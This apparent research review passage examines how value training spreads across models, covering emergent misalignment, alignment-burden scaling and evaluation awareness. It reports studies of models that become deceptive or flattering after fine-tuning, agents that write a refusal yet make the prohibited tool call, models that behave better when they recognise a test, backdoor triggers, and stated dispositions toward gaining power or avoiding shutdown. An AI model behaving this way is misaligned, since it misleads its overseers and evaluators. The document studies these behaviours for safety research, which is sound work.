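The DPO data came from public preference datasets, with each pair sorted by the value it best illustrated. This gave enough data for 49 of the values. For SFT, another model wrote 5,000 conversations per value in which the assistant put that value first. The trained models were then tested on 11,188 scenarios in which following one value leads to a different action than following another. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a plain yes or no about pruning roses before a frost.

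As before, the transfer score is the share of the remaining gap that training closed, so a rise in adherence from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5. Each combination of base model and method produces a matrix of these scores, with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 tested values.

Training on one value changed many others. In Qwen3 8B with DPO, the average score for the trained value was 0.33, and the other values moved up or down by 0.18 on average. The largest drop was 0.79.

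Rank correlation measures how similarly two matrices order the effects, and is 1 when the order is the same. The average over all pairs of matrices was 0.76, but the pairs split clearly into a group with higher correlations and a group with lower ones.

| What differs between the two matrices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Size class only | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Model family only | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Size class and family | 0.90 to 0.94 |
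| Training method only (DPO or SFT) | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Training method and model | 0.58 to 0.68 |

The pattern varied little between models but changed considerably with the training method, even within one model. This is some of the best evidence on preferences that training matters more than size. It doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the DPO and SFT data came from different sources and DPO followed an earlier round of SFT.

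The high correlations may also overstate how specific the shared pattern is. If almost any fine-tuning makes a model less preachy, every matrix will have high scores throughout that column. The matrices would then correlate even if the models shared no particular link, such as one between honesty and humility.

Two size classes are too few to establish a scaling trend. The step from Olmo 7B to Olmo 32B is the clearer test of size, since Qwen3 30B uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how strong the effects are. The average effect on the trained value ranged from 0.26 to 0.42 across the eight combinations of model and method, so the largest was about 1.6 times the smallest.

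### Predicting the spread before training

If the pattern depends on how a model represents values, a developer might be able to predict it without training anything. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring how similar each pair of values was and checking whether training on one value affected the other more when the two were similar.

Comparing written definitions of the values was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods used the model's internal activations and reached about 0.45. One of them computes a persona vector for each value, which is the average activations for responses that follow the value minus the average for responses that oppose it. Two values count as similar if their vectors point in similar directions. Some of the improvement came from using example responses instead of definitions, since an ordinary text-comparison model also did much better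 with them.

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20% of the variation in ranks. Even a perfect similarity measure would have reached only about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer isn't. For example, training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

The similarities between values correlated across models at 0.84 on average. This suggests that the models organise values in related ways, which could explain why training spreads in a similar pattern. But it's weaker evidence than the direct comparison of the matrices, because internal similarity predicts transfer only moderately well and doesn't predict its strength. The shared structure is also loose. When Liu and colleagues sorted 266 values into four groups using Olmo 32B and again using Qwen3 8B, the underlying similarities correlated at 0.82, but the groupings agreed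 at only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

Persona vectors still helped predict whether a model would return to its trained values after a reply that violated them. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted such a reply into the conversation. Models were more likely to return to their values when the vectors for those values were more similar to each other (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the written definitions was not a significant predictor. A developer could compare vectors before training to find values that work against each other, although the experiment covered only one base model.

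Work on emergent misalignment also finds that a model's state before training helps to predict the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that prompts produced more harmful answers after training when the base model had represented them as closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, no general direction for misalignment carried over from one misaligned model to another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the model's answers to particular prompts would be afterwards. A developer may therefore be able to reuse the prediction method on a new model, but would have to repeat the measurements.

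### How much the strength varies

Emergent misalignment is the clearest evidence that identical data can have very different effects on different models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with one procedure. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, on prompts outside the training topic. Their score has the same form as Liu and colleagues' score for a rise, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model always misbehaves.

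| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 |

Size doesn't explain this order. The two Gemma 3 models changed by almost the same amount, and the larger Qwen3 model changed slightly less than the smaller one. Some of the differences may have little to do with values. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability, so part of its score could reflect lost competence. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, the trained adapters could change the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the same procedure may have had less effect on it.

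Two models can also have the same overall misalignment score but generalise differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the eight questions commonly used to measure emergent misalignment. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Many pairs also differed in training data, so the choice of model may not fully explain these differences.

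Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, did find a relation with size, across a much wider range of sizes. They fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. The models then completed neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B became clearly more misaligned than their comparison copies in both training runs. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67.

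The two results can both be right, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters. An experiment on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters could miss an effect that appears only above 200 billion. But that threshold doesn't apply to all data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

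Chance and the length of training matter too. Llama 3.1 70B became significantly misaligned in only one of two runs on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure this kind of variation. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment appeared only after the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task. Two models trained for the same number of steps may therefore be at different stages, which could explain some apparent effects of size.

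### Using a small model to train a larger one

Even if models differ in how strongly they respond to training, a developer may be able to use the same preference model to train more than one of them. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model based on Gemma 2B and used it, without retraining it, to train Gemma 2 9B. The preference model combines an overall quality score with a component for circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The 9B model wrote several answers to each prompt, the preference model compared them, and training favoured the winners.

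Over three rounds, the 9B model's length-adjusted win rate on a standard chat test rose from 38.4% to 52.2%. With an ordinary reward model based on Gemma 2B, it rose to 48.8%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new design.

The small preference model also did no worse than a larger one when Huang and colleagues used each to train Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model's win rate was 44.8% with the 2B preference model and 41.9% with the 8B one. The 8B preference model was much better at picking the best answer on a separate test (71.0% correct against 57.6%), so a more accurate preference model didn't reliably produce a better trained model. With ordinary reward models, the two sizes led to almost the same win rate.

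The tests show that a small model's judgements can improve a larger model, which is encouraging for developers who want to collect preferences once and use them for several models. But the tests measured general answer quality, with no preference stated in the prompt, so they don't show that the larger model will generalise from those judgements as the small one would.

### From chat to agents

Nearly all of these comparisons use chat or other short text prompts, and the pattern might change when a model can act. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that researchers can't infer an agent's behaviour from tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its information, carries out its commands and stores its memory. The inference works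 only if the model's answers carry over to its behaviour in the scaffolds people use.

They give four reasons for doubt:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might state that the model will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself. An agent would see a workspace full of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email about a new version, and would have to work out what this meant for it.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few options. An agent builds its actions from many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
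- **Interaction.** A questionnaire ends after one answer, while an agent adapts to the results of its actions.
- **Internal processing.** A scaffold adds memory and prompts for planning, which change how the model reaches a decision.

The most relevant evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is that models acting as agents often carry out harmful requests that they refuse in chat, even without a jailbreak. In another experiment, RL from human feedback corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of their other evidence is less relevant. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this concerns the model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. They accept that the evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

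They extend the argument to training, because preference training also usually compares short text answers. Training the model inside a scaffold would help, but perhaps not enough, since customers can put the model into scaffolds its developer has never seen.

The objection applies in part to Liu and colleagues' results. Their test was more realistic than a questionnaire, because a simulated user wrote to the model and the model replied freely, but it was still a chat without tools. When choosing the 66 values, they also excluded any that a judge could recognise only over a long interaction or when the model had tools. They therefore found the stable pattern only for values that show up in a short chat.

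More direct tests show that errors can go in either direction. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models refused prompts in text-only chat but broke the rules far more often when given the same prompts with working tools. Some wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway, so a grader who read only the text would have counted the response as safe.

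*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness in agents handling legitimate but risky requests. Chat studies had found that later training, even on harmless data, can erode safety, and the researchers had expected the same in agents. Chat training can also improve agents directly, as Li and colleagues found when midtraining followed by chat examples sharply reduced harmful actions in their email test.

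## How to measure the effects of size and method, and what would decide between the views

Most experiments so far have given every model the same training and compared the results. Researchers can also fix the result and measure how much training each model needs to reach it. In October 2026, Canale proposed a framework that expresses whether alignment gets easier with size as a number that experiments can estimate.

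### Effort to reach a fixed target

The alignment burden is the effort that a training method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, such as giving false answers to at most 10% of a set of questions. Canale models it as a power law in the number of parameters N:

B(N) = a · N^α

The constant a sets the overall level of effort, and the exponent α determines how fast effort grows with size. Each combination of risk, method and test has its own values. If B₁ and B₂ are the efforts at sizes N₁ and N₂, then

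α = log(B₂ / B₁) / log(N₂ / N₁)

Suppose a method needs 100 training examples at one billion parameters and 400 at ten billion. Then α = log 4 / log 10 = 0.60. The number of examples grows more slowly than the model, so the number per billion parameters falls from 100 to 40.

Whether scaling helps depends on how α compares with the growth of the developer's budget. Canale's basic rule assumes a budget that grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, alignment takes a shrinking share of the budget, and Canale says that scaling helps. If α is above 1, the share keeps growing, which Canale calls alignment debt. For a budget that grows as N^β, the threshold is β instead of 1.

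Effort and budget also have to be measured in the same unit. Training on one example takes about ten times as much compute at ten billion parameters as at one billion, so the exponent in compute is the exponent in examples plus one. In the example above, the compute exponent is 1.60. The table shows how alignment's share of the budget changes when the model grows tenfold.

| Effort and budget | Effort grows | Budget grows | Share of budget |
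|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, against number of parameters | 4 times | 10 times | Falls to 0.4 times |
| Compute, against pretraining on the same amount of text | 40 times | 10 times | Rises to 4 times |
| Compute, against pretraining on text that grows with the model | 40 times | 100 times | Falls to 0.4 times |

The same measurements therefore count as debt under one reasonable budget and as progress under two others.

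Estimates from small models can also be too optimistic. Suppose a risk has an easy part that takes 90 · N^0.2 units of effort and a hard part that takes 10 · N, with N in billions of parameters. At one billion, the easy part accounts for most of the effort, and the total grows like N^0.28. At 100 billion, the hard part accounts for most of it, and the total grows like N^0.85. Canale proves that whenever the total effort is a sum of such terms with different exponents, a line fitted to small models underestimates the effort at larger sizes.

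### The pilot on Qwen2.5

Canale registered the analysis and decision rule in advance, then trained seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to correct three behaviours:

- sycophancy, where the model agrees with a view that the user has just stated
- false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions
- risky stated dispositions, such as answers that favour gaining power or avoiding shutdown

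The burden was the number of examples a model needed to meet the target at two checkpoints in a row without losing more than two points on a test of general knowledge. The backdoor experiments were a separate part of the study and used five chat models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The table gives the exponents in compute, with intervals that allow for the five analyses. Canale gave a verdict only if the whole interval lay below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1.

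| Behaviour | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | | Undetermined |

For stated dispositions, a model ten times larger needed about 30% as many examples. Each example took ten times as much compute, so total compute roughly tripled. For truthfulness, the number of examples needed fell enough to keep total compute about the same.

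A behaviour's frequency was a poor predictor of how hard it was to correct. Before training, the share of answers that agreed with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the larger models did not need more examples to correct this. Testing released models would have shown that sycophancy gets worse with size, but not how many examples it takes to correct.

Canale then repeated the truthfulness and disposition analyses on five Qwen3 base models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions, so both conclusions held. But the disposition result depended on the smallest model, which never met the target because it lost too much general ability during training. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

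### What the pilot leaves open

The advantage of size shrinks towards the top of the range. When Canale fitted only models with at least three billion parameters, the exponent for dispositions rose from 0.48 to 0.71, and the estimated slope at 72 billion was 0.99. For truthfulness, the slope at the top of the range was 1.15, though its interval ran from 0.04 to 2.34. The burden may therefore grow about as fast as the model at the sizes that matter most to developers.

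For truthfulness, larger models also started closer to the target of 10% false answers, with the untrained models' rate falling from 53% to 12% as size increased. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. On Qwen3, the verdict stayed the same after this change.

All three corrections used questions with two possible answers, so the models may partly have learned to handle the format. Canale trained only low-rank adapters and used one method per risk, so the pilot can't compare methods. The training method changed the result in another of Canale's analyses, which used published data on small Pythia models trained to resist adversarial attacks. The compute needed to reach the target grew as N^0.60 when training used a strong attack, but no model of any size reached the target when training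 used a weaker one.

The burden also doesn't measure how far a correction spreads. In the Qwen2.5 models, training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy changed neither rate by more than two points. The five views are mostly about this spread, so deciding between them requires a different experiment.

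### An experiment on preference-conditioned behaviour

The pilot varied size and kept the method fixed, while most comparisons of SFT and RL did the reverse. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), a study of how further training reduces a model's ability to follow perspectives given in its context, comes closer to varying both. It covers three model families but applies only SFT to all three. It uses DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini and RL from human feedback only on Llama 3.1, so a difference between DPO and RL could come from the model. A decisive experiment has to apply every method to every model.

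Canale recommends testing at least five sizes across two orders of magnitude, all starting from base models. Qwen2.5 has the widest range of sizes, but its models also differ in architecture and pretraining. Pythia models were all trained on the same text in the same order, which isolates the effect of size better, but the largest has only 12 billion parameters and the smallest are too weak to follow a preference. Using both families would show whether a trend in Qwen2.5 also appears when pretraining is held constant.

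The conditions could state target levels, such as "formality 0.8, reading difficulty 0.3", because programs can score these attributes without a reward model. Each base model would go through five kinds of training:

- SFT
- DPO
- RL
- documents that explain why different readers want different levels, then SFT
- equally long documents that describe the levels without giving reasons, then SFT

Five sizes, two families and three random seeds bring the total to 150 training runs before any controls. Canale's main pilot took 67 runs and only 68 GPU hours, but it trained small adapters on short questions. RL on full-length answers would take far more GPU hours.

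#### Matching the data and the starting success

Hou and colleagues found that RL's advantage over SFT depended on whether they matched the two methods on questions, correct responses or total responses. Just removing the questions that RL had never solved improved SFT's transfer, even though it left about 10,000 examples instead of 15,600.

The simplest solution is to run RL first and save every response. SFT can then train on all of them, with each condition rewritten to state the levels the response achieved. DPO can use pairs in which one response came closer to the requested levels. Repeating SFT and DPO on responses from an unrelated model would show how much the source of the responses matters. Each method should also use the same range of levels and wordings.

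A model that has learned the training task better may appear to generalise better. To avoid mistaking one for the other, researchers can train each model until its steering error, the distance between the requested and delivered levels, falls to 0.15 on new questions with familiar conditions. The amount of training this takes is the burden B(N), and runs that never reach 0.15 should stay in the analysis as failures. Researchers compare the models under unfamiliar conditions only after this training.

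Separating the effect of size from the effect of training requires both the final error and the improvement from the starting error. Suppose a small model's error starts at 0.45 on all conditions, and training lowers it to 0.15 on familiar conditions and 0.30 on new ones, so half of the improvement carries over. A large model's error starts at 0.20 and falls to 0.15 on familiar conditions and 0.16 on new ones. The large model carries over 80% of its improvement and ends with a lower error on new conditions, but training reduced that error by only 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the small model.

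#### What to hold out

Researchers should first test conditions that differ from training in one way, then conditions that differ in several. To test new preferences, they could leave every formality level above 0.5 out of training, or leave out a whole attribute whose score doesn't depend on length. To test new tasks, they could have a model trained to answer questions write summaries. To test new wordings, they could replace "formality 0.8" with "write this as you would for a judge".

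#### Controls

To check for conditionalisation, one control keeps the responses but replaces the condition with a fixed irrelevant sentence. This control needs to be repeated with different sentences, because in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment on boxed answers, the rate of boxing outside mathematics ranged from 21.5% to 62.5% depending on the neutral sentence. It also needs as much data as the main runs, because Riché and Warncke found in one setup that irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more strongly in larger datasets.

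Another control is to state each condition in thousands of different ways. If this improves results on new wordings, using a single template had tied the behaviour to its exact words. Riché and Warncke also recommend separate system prompts for the baseline, the treatment and the test, so that no model has the advantage of a familiar prompt. Even when the wording varies, the special markers around a system prompt can become a cue, so some tests should have no system prompt.

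Testing the view that conditioning only hides behaviour would require separate training runs, in which some responses show an unwanted trait, such as flattery, under a condition that requests it. Researchers would then look for ordinary prompts that elicit flattery more often than they did before training. They should include prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to the one the condition produces, because Kwon and colleagues found that similar wording was a less reliable guide. They should also check that the model learned something. Riché and Warncke point out that if a prompt already produces everything in the training data, the model has little left to learn, and the trait stays rare for that reason alone.

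#### Retests

Researchers should retest each model after further training on harmless chats, and again after RL on unrelated tasks. Tests of general ability can't replace this retest, because de la Fuente and Conmy found that later training could erase aligned behaviour while leaving science scores intact. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies models trained to have a particular character and then rewarded for misbehaviour, uses a useful set of measures: open questions about misalignment, three agentic scenarios, a test of lying under pressure and a test of instruction following.

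For the agentic tests, the condition would move to the system message of a model with tools. The levels would have to apply to what the agent does, such as how much risk it accepts before asking for permission, as well as how it writes.

The sycophancy result in the pilot shows that several seeds are essential. The only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples than the 32-billion model, and the exponent from seven billion up was 1.22. Canale then added two more runs at that size, which needed no more examples than the 14- and 32-billion models, and the exponent fell to 0.93. Even with several seeds, small effects will be hard to measure. With five sizes across two orders of magnitude, estimating α to within 0.1 requires knowing the burden at each size to within about 11%.

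### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One conditioned model can serve new preferences | Training reduces steering error on levels and attributes it never covered | The improvement stops at the edge of the training range, or the untrained model does equally well |
| Larger models are more robust | With equal success on familiar conditions, larger models have lower error on new ones and lose less in later training, in both families | The gap between familiar and new conditions stays the same or widens with size |
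| The training objective matters more than size | SFT, DPO and RL differ more than model sizes do, even when they share responses | The differences disappear once the responses are the same, or are smaller than those between sizes |
| Reasons should come first | Documents with reasons improve behaviour on new tasks and in agents more than equally long documents without them | Both kinds of document work equally well, or the benefit disappears after later training |
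| Conditioning hides behaviour | Ordinary prompts that resemble training restore the unwanted trait | A broad search finds no prompt that restores it above the original model's rate |

Any comparison between the effects of size and training method depends on the range of sizes chosen, since a hundredfold increase in parameters has more room to make a difference than a tenfold one. The effect of method may also change with size. Suppose that after SFT the error on new conditions is 0.40 at one billion parameters and 0.30 at ten billion. If RL gives 0.35 and 0.25, increasing the size lowers the error by 0.10 with either method, and switching from SFT to RL lowers it by 0.05 at either size. If RL instead gives 0.35 and 0.15, switching lowers the error by 0.05 in the small model and 0.15 in the large one. Reporting only the average reduction of 0.10 would hide this difference.

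To test the search for prompts that restore hidden behaviour, researchers could plant a behaviour with a known trigger in some of the models and see how often the search finds it.

### Tests that no longer separate models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a test saturated when the best models' scores are close to the highest level observed and statistically indistinguishable from each other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews a study that used this kind of measure and found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated.

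Agentic safety tests have the same problem. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on Anthropic's agentic misalignment evaluation, which includes scenarios like the email-agent test. On a newer set of scenarios, *AM-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and gave complete reasons for doing so 99.5% of the time. Many open models still often fail such tests, so an experiment across a wide range of model sizes could produce informative scores at one end of the range and almost none at the other.

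A method can look less effective in larger models if their rate of harmful behaviour is already low. Suppose a method halves harmful behaviour at every size, from 40% to 20% in a small model and from 2% to 1% in a large one. At the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), detecting the change in the small model takes about 80 scenarios with the method and 80 without it. Detecting it in the large model takes about 2,300 of each. With only 100 of each, researchers would probably conclude that the method works only in small models.

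Harder scenarios are the obvious remedy, and a pilot at the largest size should check that they are hard enough before the main experiment. More detailed scoring also helps. AM-Bench rates a model's reasoning separately from its actions, which can reveal differences among models that all act well. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that comparing pairs of transcripts helps identify the more capable model even on tasks that both solved. The method's advantage shrinks as tasks become easier for all the models, but it shrinks least in agentic tasks, where models can reach the same result in very different ways. These comparisons measure capability, so researchers would still have to show that they can also measure adherence to a preference.

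### Models that recognise tests

A conditioned model learns to change its behaviour in response to its context, which includes any signs of a test. If larger models recognise tests more easily and behave better in them, robustness will appear to grow with size even if ordinary users see no improvement. Canale's protocol calls for checking this, but the pilot did not include that check.

The effect of size on recognition is less regular than the smooth rise that an earlier study reported across model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared several sizes within each family and measured how well the models' activations separated test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Qwen2.5 models scored 0.79 at three billion parameters, 0.69 at seven billion and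 0.75 at 14 billion. In Gemma 2, the score fell steadily, from 0.76 at two billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. Recognition could therefore exaggerate the benefit of size in one family and hide it in another.

The cues that models cite for recognising a test also change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models whether prompts came from a test and had them explain their answers. In models below five billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details, such as multiple-choice options. At around 12 to 14 billion, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons referred to known benchmarks or the likely purpose of the question. The models may not have used the cues they cited, but if the pattern is real, rewriting a test to look natural will disguise it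 better from small models than from large ones.

Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't reveal whether it noticed while responding to the original prompt, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Its written reasoning is also an unreliable guide. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

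Measuring the effect on behaviour is more informative. Each agentic scenario could have two versions with the same choice, one that looks like a test and one built from realistic files and messages. Suppose that in the test-like version, the rate of harmful actions falls from 20% in a small model to 5% in a large one, but in the realistic version it falls only from 22% to 18%. The improvement with size is then 15 percentage points in the test-like version and 4 in the realistic version, and the realistic version gives the better estimate for ordinary use.

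Researchers can also change the activations associated with recognising a test. When Singh and Chaudhary did this and also rewrote the prompt, the models changed their answer from "test" to "ordinary use" in about 70% of cases, compared with 48% for rewriting alone and 27% for changing the activations alone. They measured only how the models classified the prompts. In the deciding experiment, researchers would also have to check whether the models' actions change, and apply the same intervention to ordinary prompts to see whether it alters behaviour for other reasons.
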